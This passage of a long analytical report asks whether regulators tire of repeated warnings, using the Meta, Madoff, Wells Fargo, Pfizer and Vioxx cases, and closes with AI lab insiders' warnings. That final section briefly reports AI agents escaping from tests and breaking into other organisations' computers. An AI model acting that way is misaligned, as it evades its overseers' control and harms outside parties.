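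Haugen's material probably mattered here too. The state's lawyer questioned Zuckerberg about "cross-check", a list of celebrities and politicians whose posts got special review. The *Journal* had revealed the list using Haugen's documents. Jurors found that the company's statements about enforcing its rules equally were wilful violations. Two disclosures, made three years apart and about quite different misconduct, seem to have contributed to the same verdict.

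Legal powers mattered at least as much as the disclosures. In August, most states other than New Mexico gave up future claims over Cambridge Analytica for about $459 million in total, as part of the child-safety settlement. New Mexico, with 2.1 million people, won 54 times as much at trial over a wider set of statements. Its law let the jury count each statement once for every person it might have reached. Lawyers in the child-safety cases also had to get around Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. They argued that the apps' design, rather than the posts, caused the harm. Once a jury had accepted that argument, the harms that Haugen described in 2021 became much more expensive for Meta.

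Section 230 still limited what the courts could do. The judge in the New Mexico child-safety case agreed that autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations helped make the platforms addictive for teenagers, but he left all three in place. He did so partly because of that law and free-speech protections, and partly because rules for Meta alone could unfairly damage it and not its competitors. Instead, he ordered Meta to hide "like" counts from teenagers by default, stop most notifications to them at night and during school hours, and limit them to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram.

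### What may survive the appeals

Meta says it disagrees with the privacy verdict and has a constitutional right to manage its platforms as it thinks best. It denies selling user data and says New Mexico never proved the statements misled or harmed any actual consumer. Its chief legal officer said in October that the company was confident of winning on appeal.

Knauth and Novak Jones (2026) report in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* that several law professors think the company has a good chance of reducing the penalty. The dispute is mostly about how to count violations. Peter Ormerod of Villanova University thinks the judgment is most vulnerable on whether a violation can be counted without proof that a particular person saw or relied on the statement. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University objects that the calculation seems to count the same people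 repeatedly. Daryl Lim of Penn State Dickinson Law notes that the penalty's size alone does not make it invalid, because state law allows a penalty for each wilful violation.

The two New Mexico juries used very different counting methods. In the child-safety case, the court told jurors to estimate how many people under 18 had used the platform because they lacked proper information about its risks, or would have stayed away had they known. Their estimate was 75,000. The jury in the privacy case counted everyone who might have come across a statement, 26 times over. If an appeal court counted each resident of the state only once, the total would fall to 2.1 million violations. At the judge's average of $569 per violation, the penalty would be about $1.2 billion, less than a twentieth of the original and less than the $3.45 billion that Meta proposed as the maximum a court could justify.

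Meta could then ask the US Supreme Court to rule that the penalty is unconstitutionally excessive. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects an appeal to take two to three years, with interest accruing on the penalty. The final cost of the scandal that Wylie made famous in 2018 may therefore not be known until 2029.

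## Do financial regulators respond less to repeated warnings?

Finance is a good place to look for response fatigue because when a regulator like the SEC ignores a warning, the lack of an applicable law is unlikely to be the reason. Meta's critics spent years looking for laws that fitted what its insiders had revealed, but people who report financial fraud seldom have that problem. The SEC can demand a firm's records and take it to court, and under a 2010 law it pays people whose tips lead to large penalties.

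Inspectors have reviewed regulators' files on two such failures. The SEC received warnings about Bernard Madoff for 16 years, and the main US bank regulator knew about hundreds of complaints at Wells Fargo more than six years before it penalised the bank. In both cases, officials made mistakes the first time they looked into the warnings, and those mistakes are hard to attribute to repetition.

### Four warnings about Madoff

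Until he confessed in December 2008, Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying existing investors with money from new ones. Senators put the size of the fraud at $50 billion. Harry Markopolos, an investment analyst from Boston, warned the SEC about Madoff four times between 2000 and 2008. His warnings are a useful test of whether regulators respond less to repetition, because he made much the same argument to the same agency for eight years. However, he never worked for Madoff, so these were not insider disclosures.

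After Madoff confessed, the SEC's inspector general searched about 3.7 million emails and interviewed 122 people to find out how the agency had missed the fraud. Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, told senators that the SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff, counting all versions of Markopolos's submission up to 2005 as one.

Markopolos's first submission, in May 2000, was eight pages long. According to his own timeline, which Regulatory Compliance Watch published, Ed Manion of the SEC's Boston office phoned in September 2001 and asked him to submit the case again. He did so that October, adding five pages. (Kotz dates the second version to March 2001.) In 2001, according to Insurance Journal's *Documents Reveal How SEC Botched Madoff Securities Investigations* (2009), Markopolos said that Madoff might be "incredibly talented and/or lucky", might be using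 an unspecified process that needed investigation, or might be running a Ponzi scheme. His caution was reasonable, but it gave a busy official an innocent explanation to accept. The SEC opened no investigation after either version.

The third version, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud" (2005), was much blunter. It listed about 30 warning signs, including impossibly steady returns and an unrealistic amount of options trading, and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". Boston staff wanted an investigation, as Kotz explained at the hearing published in the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010). But the agency was trying to stop its offices from hoarding cases, so Boston sent this one to New York, where Madoff worked. The head of the Boston office emailed his counterpart there to stress its importance, and Boston followed up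 a couple of weeks later to check that somebody had taken the case.

The New York office did investigate, but badly. Its staff had little experience and doubted the complaint almost immediately. One investigator wrote of having "some qualms about a self identified independent fraud analyst". The staff also discounted Markopolos because he was not an insider and had mentioned a bounty. Kotz pointed out that suspecting him over the bounty made no sense, because he could have earned one only if the offence was front-running (trading ahead of customers' orders to profit from the price change), a possibility he had raised but called unlikely.

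The investigators turned down his offer of more evidence and spent most of their time on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. They asked the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), an industry body that held trading data, whether Madoff had any options positions on a particular date. It reported none, and they took no further steps.

Markopolos made his last attempt in April 2008, when he sent an email titled *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York* to Jonathan Sokobin, the SEC's head of risk assessment. He attached his earlier submission and added new evidence, including a secondhand account of a fund manager who asked Madoff for his trading records, found that none matched the public price feed for options, and withdrew his money. The SEC did not open an examination in the eight months before Madoff confessed.

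### Whether the SEC had tired of Markopolos

The SEC investigated the third version of Markopolos's complaint but not the first two, whereas its response should have shrunk each time if staff had been getting tired of him. A Boston employee had asked him to resubmit. The New York investigators doubted the complaint as soon as they read it, and Sokobin had been in his job only since March 2008, according to testimony released by the SEC. The clearest loss of interest was among the people helping Markopolos. According to his timeline, this happened in 2008, when they were busy with more pressing matters as markets fell.

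Lack of expertise explains the failure of 2005 much better. Markopolos told Sokobin that the New York branch chief seemed to lack the mathematical background to understand the violations. But the most important check needed little mathematics. Kotz told the committee that a single letter or phone call to an independent body that recorded trades would have exposed Madoff. Examiners had drafted such a letter to the NASD during an earlier examination but never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review. They would have received very little data, since Madoff was not making the trades.

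Staff also had reasons to move on quickly. Kotz described a supervisor who ended an examination at Madoff's firm because time was up, although the examiners wanted to continue. Markopolos told senators that the SEC promoted examiners largely for the number of examinations they completed. Pursuing a difficult case hurts an examiner who is judged this way, whether the warning is new or repeated.

The other complaints show a different failure.

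| Date | Source | Main point | What the SEC did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Information about an associate of Madoff | "100%" safe investments, all placed through Madoff | Pursued the associate, and got trading records from Madoff himself |
| 2000, 2001, 2005 | Markopolos | Returns too steady and options trading too large to be real | Investigated after the 2005 version, mainly whether Madoff should register |
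| May 2003 | A hedge fund manager | Doubtful options trading, and returns unrelated to the stock market for over ten years | Examined him for front-running, and never sent the letter to the NASD |
| April 2004 | Another firm's internal emails, found by SEC examiners | Step-by-step argument that the options trades could not be real | Examined him for front-running again, and ignored a report of no activity in his account |
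| October 2005 | An anonymous investor who had withdrawn over $5 million | A secretive firm, possibly running a massive scheme | No new examination |
| December 2006, March 2008 | A "concerned citizen" | An investor's assets mixed with the firm's, and two sets of records | No new examination |

Two of these examinations were open at the same time in different offices, and neither team knew about the other until Madoff mentioned it. Kotz told senators that "nobody kind of counted it up".

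Handling the complaints separately made the evidence look much weaker than it was. Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a respected trader is running a Ponzi scheme, and that each complaint is four times as likely if he is running one than if he isn't. One complaint raises the examiner's estimate to only 4 per cent, but six independent complaints raise it to 98 per cent. The real complaints would justify a lower figure, since several relied on the same published returns. Still, six officials who each read one complaint could all reasonably think fraud unlikely, even though together they had strong evidence of it. To outsiders, the agency would seem to have stopped paying attention to the warnings.

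Poor examinations also did harm. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and Kotz found that this reassured some of them. The people who complained to the SEC had therefore unintentionally helped improve Madoff's reputation.

### Seven hundred complaints at Wells Fargo

At Wells Fargo, the warnings came from insiders. Managers wanted each household to have eight of the bank's products, and employees under pressure to meet sales goals opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Other employees reported this to the bank's ethics hotline. From 2005 onward, the bank's board received reports showing that sales violations were the largest category of hotline cases.

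The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, was receiving the same reports by early 2010. According to Treasury OIG's audit *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities* (2020), an examiner read in December 2009 of 521 complaints of alleged sales violations so far that year. At a meeting in January 2010, examiners raised 700 such cases with Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the bank's branches. She replied that there were many complaints because the bank's culture encouraged valid ones, which the bank then investigated and dealt with.

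This was a clever answer because a bank whose staff trust the hotline can get more calls than one whose staff are afraid to use it. The examiners could have checked by reading a sample of the sales complaints and finding out what caused them. But the OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) found no evidence that they investigated further after the meeting. In July of the year of the meeting, examiners reviewed 14 hotline cases of all kinds and found no problems with how the bank had handled them, but they paid too little attention to what employees were reporting.

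Examiners missed later chances too. In 2011, they dropped a planned review of the hotline because they had looked at it in 2010. They also replaced a 66-day review of ordinary employees' pay with a 20-day review of how the bank audited pay. In October and December 2013, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that employees were forging signatures and opening accounts without customers' knowledge. In January 2014, the OCC told the bank that an examination had found nothing in its branch pay scheme to encourage aggressive selling, but the examiners had not tested any of the employees' allegations.

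Skipping a review because of an earlier one is close to fatigue, but the examiners seem to have felt reassured rather than bored. They told Treasury OIG that Tolstedt's explanation had sounded reasonable and unrehearsed, that the bank had a solid reputation, and that banks don't fail because of deposit accounts. They were also short of staff and handling two large enforcement orders against the bank. The OCC planned examinations 6 to 18 months ahead, which made it hard to add anything.

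One of the examiners' explanations does sound like fatigue. They said that newspapers often publish articles like those in the *Los Angeles Times*, that reporters often lack all the facts, and that the OCC rarely changes its plans because of press allegations. This suggests that years of stories about other banks had made them less responsive to a good one about Wells Fargo. But discounting press allegations could also have been a sensible rule that failed in this case, and people explaining their own mistake may not identify its cause reliably. The articles still had some effect, since the OCC added sales practices to its plan for fiscal year 2015 after discussing the December article with the bank.

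Like the SEC, the OCC had trouble connecting the whistleblower cases it received. Between March 2012 and September 2016, its customer assistance group passed on 14 cases about the bank's sales practices to the large-bank supervisors, whose files had no documentation for eight of them. The OCC kept whistleblower cases in three systems, and the only one that covered all the cases did not record how each ended. Treasury OIG thought proper tracking could have revealed the rise in complaints and helped the OCC act sooner.

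Partial action also relieved some of the pressure. In March 2010, the OCC ordered the bank to build a company-wide system for managing complaints. The OCC closed the order in October 2013, before the bank had finished, and moved the remaining work into a broader demand about managing risk. The system was still not fully in place in April 2017. The OCC had formally responded to the complaints, but nobody had found out why there were so many.

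The city of Los Angeles sued Wells Fargo in May 2015. In June, the OCC issued five formal demands about the bank's sales practices. In September 2016, the bank paid penalties of $35 million to the OCC, $100 million to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and $50 million to the city and county. Fox Business' *Bank Regulator Rips Its Own Supervision of Wells Fargo Sales Practices* reports up to 2 million phony accounts.

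The case gives little support to the simplest version of the accumulation view. The regulator had received hundreds of complaints by 2010 but acted only after newspaper reports. Complaints can't have a cumulative effect on an agency if nobody there considers them together.

Wells Fargo also made the problem look small. Executives told the OCC in January 2014 that the bank had dismissed 30 employees, which examiners thought trivial in a workforce of about 200,000. The bank later reported 230 dismissals and resignations. In 2020, the OCC alleged that this figure was also misleading, because the branch division was dismissing 1,000 to 2,000 people a year for sales misconduct. Wells Fargo admitted that year that some of the division's leaders had impeded the OCC's examinations in 2015 by playing down the problem. A regulator may therefore seem tired of a subject when the firm has misled it about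 the scale of the problem.

### What the SEC's tip figures show

Congress created the SEC's present whistleblower programme in 2010. It pays people who volunteer original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million, giving them 10 to 30 per cent of the money the SEC collects. The information can come from a person's own analysis as well as from inside knowledge, so an outsider like Markopolos could qualify today for exposing the Ponzi scheme itself.

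The programme's latest figures come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) and *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), except the total number of tips for 2024, which comes from the whistleblower law firm Phillips & Cohen. The last three rows are calculated from the others.

| | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tips received | About 24,980 | About 27,000 |
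| Tips from the same two people | Over 14,000 | About 12,000 |
| Total awards | Over $255 million | Over $60 million |
| People who received awards | 47 | 48 |
| Tips from everybody else | Under 11,000 | About 15,000 |
| Average award per person | $5.4 million | $1.25 million |
| Penalties collected, if awards were 10 to 30 per cent | $850 million to $2.55 billion | $200 million to $600 million |

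Two people sent about 56 per cent of all tips in 2024 and 44 per cent in 2025. The total rose by 8 per cent, but tips from everyone else rose by about 37 per cent. Using the total to measure how many people were coming forward would therefore greatly overestimate their number and underestimate its growth.

The SEC's main sanction for frivolous filers is a permanent bar, which it can impose on anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims for an award. It barred five people in 2025. This doesn't directly limit useless tips, because people claim awards only after a successful case, and somebody could send thousands of tips without ever making a claim. The SEC also shortened its handling of weak claims by issuing 198 preliminary summary dispositions, and it denied awards to 275 people. These measures save time when deciding who gets paid, but they don't help the staff who must read the tips.

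SEC staff probably had more tips to read. The law firm Outten & Golden (2026) links a slowdown in enforcement to a 17 per cent cut in the SEC's workforce during the year and to the new administration's priorities. With 8 per cent more tips and 17 per cent fewer people, the number of tips per employee would have risen by about 30 per cent. This is only a rough guide, since most SEC employees don't handle tips. If the agency did become slower, a first warning about a firm would have been delayed as much as a fifth warning, so the cause would be overload rather than response fatigue.

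The fall in awards is not good evidence of fatigue either. Constantine Cannon's *SEC Annual Whistleblower Report Confirms Drop Off In Whistleblower Awards* (2026), from another law firm that represents whistleblowers, says critically that the agency barely promoted the 2025 results. But almost the same number of people received awards in both years. The 2024 total included about $98 million for one pair of whistleblowers, and without them that year's average was about $3.5 million. Awards also lag years behind tips. The agency had money for more awards, since the fund that pays for them still held $318.5 million at the end of fiscal year 2025.

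Individual awards give some evidence that later information can still be valuable. In one 2025 case, the SEC was already investigating when a whistleblower explained complicated transactions to its staff, identified important witnesses and saved the staff significant time. The SEC granted an award, although it had collected no money to pay it with. In another, a group of whistleblowers shared about $12 million for help that widened an investigation and added to the charges. By comparison, a whistleblower whose tip caused the SEC to open an investigation received about $2 million. Each award depends on how much the firm paid, so the difference doesn't mean that later help is worth more.

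It is also hard to tell from these awards whether tips lead to larger penalties or faster cases. The SEC describes tips that succeeded, and its programme covers only cases with penalties above $1 million. Large frauds tend to have more witnesses and draw larger penalties, so cases with tips would have higher penalties on average even if the tips achieved nothing. A fair comparison would match cases with and without a tip by the size of the fraud and of the firm. It would also measure speed from when the misconduct began, because measuring from the start of the investigation would miss the years a tip might save by prompting the investigation sooner.

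Rising tip counts are even weaker evidence about fatigue, because they measure how willing people are to submit tips to the SEC, not how the SEC responds. The counts don't separate first warnings about a firm from later ones, and the 2025 report does not include the number of tips that led to an investigation. To test for fatigue, the agency would need to compare how quickly investigators followed up first and later tips of equal strength. Without that control, Markopolos's third submission would seem to show that persistence works, although it was also far more forceful than the first two and had the support of the head of the Boston office.

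## Does enforcement against drug companies weaken with repetition?

US prosecutors have penalised some drug companies repeatedly under the same law, so the first case can be compared with later ones. Pfizer is the best-known example. Its 2009 settlement over illegal marketing was more than five times as large as its 2004 settlement, which makes it hard to argue that officials get tired of hearing about a company. But according to a prosecutor, Pfizer was breaking the same laws while it negotiated the first settlement. The state may therefore keep penalising companies without changing their behaviour much.

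### How a qui tam suit works

Many of these cases begin with a qui tam suit under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government. Drug companies seldom bill the government for prescriptions themselves, so the legal argument is that they caused others to submit false claims. A company promotes a drug for a use that Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, does not cover. A doctor prescribes it for that use, and a pharmacy bills Medicaid. If the company knowingly caused the false claim, it owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim.

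Willett (2026), in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, a federal appeals court ruling, describes the procedure:

1. The insider files the suit under seal and serves it only on the government. The seal lasts 60 days, but a judge can extend it, often for years.
2. The government investigates and decides whether to join. If it joins, it takes the lead. If it declines, the insider may carry on alone.
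3. The government can still step in later and ask the court to dismiss the case, even if the insider objects.

A successful insider typically receives 15 to 30 per cent of the recovery.

Public attention matters little while a case is sealed, because people can't tire of a story that hasn't been reported. Government lawyers must also decide whether to join each suit, while an agency can leave a tip in a queue.

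The act generally bars suits that repeat allegations already in the news, unless the insider has independent knowledge that adds to them. It also stops a second insider from suing over the same facts while the first suit is pending. A later suit against the same company therefore has to contain something new, so these cases can't show how officials would respond to a repeat of the same allegations.

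### Pfizer's settlements of 2004 and 2009

David Franklin was a medical liaison, a scientific expert who talks to doctors, at the drug company Warner-Lambert's Parke-Davis division. In 1996, CBS News reported, he filed a qui tam suit over the marketing of Neurontin. The FDA had approved the drug only as an additional treatment for epilepsy. According to the Department of Justice's *Warner-Lambert to Pay $430 Million* (2004), the company also promoted it for pain, migraine, bipolar disorder and other conditions, even where studies had shown it didn't work. It paid doctors to attend "consultants meetings", some on lavish trips to Hawaii and the Atlanta Olympics. At one supposedly independent event, it planted people in the audience to ask helpful questions.

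Warner-Lambert agreed to plead guilty in May 2004, eight years after Franklin sued. Pfizer had bought the company in 2000, after the charged conduct took place, and now promised a compliance programme to detect any future off-label marketing (promotion for uses the FDA has not approved).

Five years later, Pfizer settled again. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Largest Health Care Fraud Settlement in Its History* traces the investigation to qui tam suits in three federal districts. The main drug in the case was Bextra, a painkiller that Pfizer had promoted for uses and doses the FDA had refused to approve because of safety concerns.

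| | 2004 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Neurontin | Bextra, Geodon, Zyvox and Lyrica, with kickback claims about others |
| Criminal penalties | $240 million | $1.3 billion |
| Civil payments | $190 million | $1 billion |
| Company that pleaded guilty | Warner-Lambert | Pharmacia & Upjohn |
| Insiders' awards | $24.64 million to Franklin | More than $102 million to six people |

In the Department of Justice's announcement, Mike Loucks, the acting US attorney in Massachusetts, said the 2009 fine showed that the authorities would not tolerate "blatant and continued disregard of the law". This is the opposite of response fatigue, although repetition was probably not the only reason for the larger penalty. The second case also covered more drugs and conduct that was arguably more dangerous. Pfizer denied all the civil allegations except some improper promotion of Zyvox.

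The law can also treat repeat offences more severely, and prosecutors can look up earlier convictions even if the public has forgotten them. Warner-Lambert's offences in the Neurontin case were felonies because the company already had a conviction under the same food and drug law.

This escalation has a limit, because a fraud conviction can shut a company out of federal health programmes, which would also hurt patients who need its drugs. In both cases a subsidiary, not Pfizer itself, pleaded guilty.

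### Four integrity agreements

The government also tried to change how Pfizer was run through corporate integrity agreements, in which a company accepts several years of compliance rules supervised by the health department's inspector general. *Pfizer to Pay $49 Million in Fraud Case* (2002) reports that Pfizer signed a five-year agreement in 2002, after a former Warner-Lambert employee sued over hidden discounts on the cholesterol drug Lipitor. Pfizer signed another in 2004, mainly about training and supervising marketing staff, and a third in 2009.

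The 2009 version, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Corporate Integrity Agreement*, required the presidents and finance directors of most business units to certify personally each year that they knew of no violations, or that they had referred any possible ones for review. Each member of the board's audit committee had to sign a resolution about the compliance programme. Pfizer also had to log doctors' questions about off-label uses, along with the sales representative involved, because a representative whose doctors ask unusually many such questions may be prompting them. These records would make it much harder for managers to claim they did not know about later violations.

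In 2018 Pfizer made another, much smaller payment of $23.85 million over claims that it had used a foundation to cover Medicare patients' share of the cost of three of its drugs. It also accepted a new five-year agreement, its fourth, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Corporate Integrity Agreement with Pfizer Inc. (#4)*.

Pfizer's record of repeat offences looks worse than its own conduct would justify, because it keeps buying companies with legal problems. The Lipitor and Neurontin cases both concerned what Warner-Lambert did before Pfizer bought it. Pfizer also settled two cases over what other companies did before it bought them, paying $784.6 million in 2016 over drug rebates at Wyeth, which it bought in 2009, and $59.7 million in January 2025 over kickbacks at Biohaven. A former Biohaven employee had sued in August 2021, the year before Pfizer bought the company, according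 to BioSpace's *Pfizer Settles Biohaven Kickback Suit for Nearly $60M*.

### Whether the state keeps responding

The consumer group Public Citizen counted 412 settlements between drug companies and federal or state governments from 1991 to 2017, worth $38.6 billion. The sums grew greatly in the 2000s and fell sharply after 2013. Fatigue could explain the fall, but so could a 2012 ruling in which a federal appeals court overturned, on free-speech grounds, a salesman's conviction for promoting a drug for unapproved uses. The ruling made similar cases riskier for prosecutors.

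More recent figures show no decline in qui tam suits. The Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports 1,297 new suits, 32 per cent more than the previous record of 980 a year earlier. Settlements and judgments also reached a record $6.8 billion, including $5.3 billion from qui tam suits. But The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total includes judgments still on appeal, among them $1.6 billion against Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. Without that case, the total would be about $5.2 billion.

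These figures also cover hospitals, insurers and military contractors, and they don't separate first suits against a company from later ones. A rise in new suits shows that insiders and their lawyers still think suing is worthwhile. Testing whether officials respond less to repeated suits would require comparing how often the government joins first suits with how often it joins later ones of similar strength.

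The government sometimes ends a case itself. Brook Jackson, who had worked for a contractor running sites in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials, sued over the trials' scientific integrity. The government first declined to join and later asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would be burdensome to litigate. In November 2026 the appeals court upheld the dismissal. Pfizer's long record did not help her, because the claims belonged to the government, which did not want to pursue them.

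A constitutional challenge is a bigger threat to these suits than fatigue. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that the qui tam provisions were unconstitutional, reasoning that people who sue for the United States are government officers who have not been properly appointed. An appeals court unanimously rejected that reasoning on 1 September 2026, as Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) explains. The court sent the case back for the judge to consider two other objections about the president's control of the executive branch.

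The Supreme Court may ultimately decide whether the qui tam provisions are constitutional. Three justices have signalled interest in the question, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Eleventh Circuit Reverses Zafirov, Holding That FCA's Qui Tam Provisions Are Constitutional*, and four must agree to hear a case. The Janssen appeal, which another court heard in March 2026, raises the same objections. If the challengers won, the government could still sue companies itself, but it would lose the qui tam suits that produced nearly four-fifths of the 2025 total.

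### Whether the penalties change the companies

Drug companies have continued to get caught breaking the law. A 2020 study by Arnold, Stewart and Beck in the medical journal *JAMA* covered 26 large drug companies, and Econsalut's *Cheap crime* (2020) reproduces its main results. Between 2003 and 2016, 22 of the companies paid a total of $33 billion in penalties for illegal activities. GlaxoSmithKline alone had 27 penalties, or almost two a year. Only four companies paid penalties worth more than 1 per cent of their revenue over the period.

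*Pharmaceutical Manufacturer Kickback Resolutions and Associated Financial Penalties, 2000-2025* (Liu, Ross and colleagues, 2026) identified 64 cases in which the government accused drug companies of paying kickbacks. Eleven companies had settled more than once. Where sales figures were available, the paper compared the penalties with US revenue from the drugs involved during the years of alleged misconduct, because a company's total revenue includes many unrelated drugs. The penalties came to about $10.25 billion, or 2.2 per cent of the $458.6 billion in revenue from those drugs.

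Whether a penalty of 2.2 per cent of a drug's revenue deters a company depends on how much the kickbacks raised sales. If 80 cents of every extra dollar in sales is profit, the penalty cancels the gain only when kickbacks produced less than about 2.8 per cent of the drug's revenue (2.2 ÷ 0.8). If the authorities catch only half of such schemes, that figure drops to 1.4 per cent. Companies would have little reason to pay kickbacks that raised sales so little, so many schemes probably made money even after the penalty. This calculation leaves out legal fees, damage to reputation and the cost of integrity agreements, but those would have to be large to change the result.

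The delay between misconduct and punishment makes repeat penalties weaker evidence that deterrence failed. In the kickback cases, the median gap was 3.8 years, so a company can begin its second offence before it is punished for the first. Pfizer withdrew Bextra in 2005, so at most about a year of that drug's promotion came after the 2004 Neurontin settlement. Lyrica is a better test because the FDA approved it in December 2004, and Pfizer did all its selling of the drug after promising to change. Pfizer paid about $50 million over Lyrica and denied the allegations. That is some evidence that the Neurontin settlement failed to deter, but much less than the headline figure of $2.3 billion suggests.

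A fairer test would count only offences that began after a company's first settlement and compare them with offences at similar companies that had not yet settled. The companies would need to be similar in size because larger ones sell more drugs and have more employees who might sue, so they would incur more penalties even if they were no worse than smaller ones.

### What the suits cost insiders

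Awards of $24 million or $50 million give a misleading picture of what most whistleblowers go through. Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed 26 people who had brought successful qui tam suits against drug companies, settled between 2001 and 2009. Twenty-two were insiders, and 18 of those had first tried to get the problem fixed within the company. Few had set out to file a qui tam suit, and many learned of the option only when they consulted a lawyer about something else, such as unfair dismissal.

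The cases took about five years on average. Thirteen people reported stress-related health problems, and six reported divorce or other serious family conflict. The awards ranged from $100,000 to $42 million, with a median of $3 million, but most recipients thought the money was not worth the time they had spent and the damage to their careers.

These were the successful cases, so the average experience is probably worse. The seal, which makes these cases independent of the news, may also add to the strain, because an insider who must keep a suit secret cannot explain the situation to colleagues or get public support.

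### Vioxx, a safety warning without a fraud claim

David Graham warned about the painkiller Vioxx from inside the regulator rather than from Merck, which made the drug. He was a drug-safety scientist at the FDA who had studied patients' records and found a higher risk of heart attacks at high doses. He said his superiors had pressed him to soften his conclusions. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after one of its own trials had also found a danger.

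That November, Graham told a Senate committee that Vioxx might have caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks and cardiac deaths, and that the country was "virtually defenseless" against another such drug. He also named five other drugs that worried him, including Bextra, which Pfizer withdrew the following spring.

Graham's complaint was largely about the FDA's weak powers. He was not accusing anyone of falsely billing the government, so he could not file a qui tam suit and collect an award. Once the FDA had approved a drug, it could ask for a stronger warning or another safety study, but it usually could not require either. It had negotiated with Merck for more than a year over the warning on Vioxx's label. In September 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to order safety studies and label changes for drugs already on the market.

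Three years is fast compared with the fifteen that tobacco regulation took after the leak, but Graham's testimony was only part of the reason. Millions of Americans had taken Vioxx, and the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, had called for stronger powers in 2006. Congress also faced a deadline, because the law that let the FDA collect fees from drug companies was about to expire, and the agency relied on those fees to pay its reviewers. Legislators had to pass a drug bill that month anyway, and they put the new safety powers into it.

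## Is the response to AI lab insiders growing or shrinking?

The response to AI lab insiders has grown so far, though the record is short, with most of it dating from 2024 or later. The broadest reaction in Congress came in September 2026, after more than two years of similar warnings. According to Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026), it drew in lawmakers who aren't often strongly involved in debates about governing AI. The insiders are mostly in David Graham's position, because they think something dangerous is happening but have no fraud to report, since no law forbids most of it.

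It is much less clear that insiders caused this growth. Over the summer, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' computers. Legislators were demanding explanations weeks before the September warning.

### An exit agreement and an open letter

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company for life. He risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that OpenAI backed down in the face of media coverage. They campaign for stronger protection of insiders, but the reversal is not in dispute. Kokotajlo's complaint was about the terms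 of a contract, so people could see what was wrong without deciding how dangerous AI is.

That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that laws protecting people who report crimes did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

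Eleven months later, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI workers who report a serious danger even if it breaks no law. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The proposal matches the signers' complaint so closely that the letter may well have influenced it, although the timing alone can't prove this.

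### Departures and a letter from 1,300 employees

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her concerns. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation. That makes the case a poor test of how outsiders respond, because most of the argument is about her rather than the product.

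A month later, several safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within about a week, warning of risks (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*, 16 February). There is little sign that Congress or either company acted in response. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, describes dramatic resignations as "not uncommon" in the industry and notes that most earlier criticism had been of OpenAI.

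In July, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some training while they investigated the break-ins, partly in response to growing concern among staff. The pauses were limited, though. OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

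### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon had spent three years training AI models, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. In the second week of September 2026 he resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said that neither company was acting responsibly, because OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake and Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt locked in a race. Nolan dates the post to Monday the 7th, while Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, dates it to the Tuesday.

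Coxon published no internal documents, but current colleagues backed him almost at once. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, said that senior employees were the most worried.

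This corroboration was unusually strong, but only for Coxon's claim about what the people building AI believe. Their colleagues are the best witnesses to those beliefs, but they are less useful as independent witnesses to the danger itself, because people who work together and read the same research can share the same mistake.

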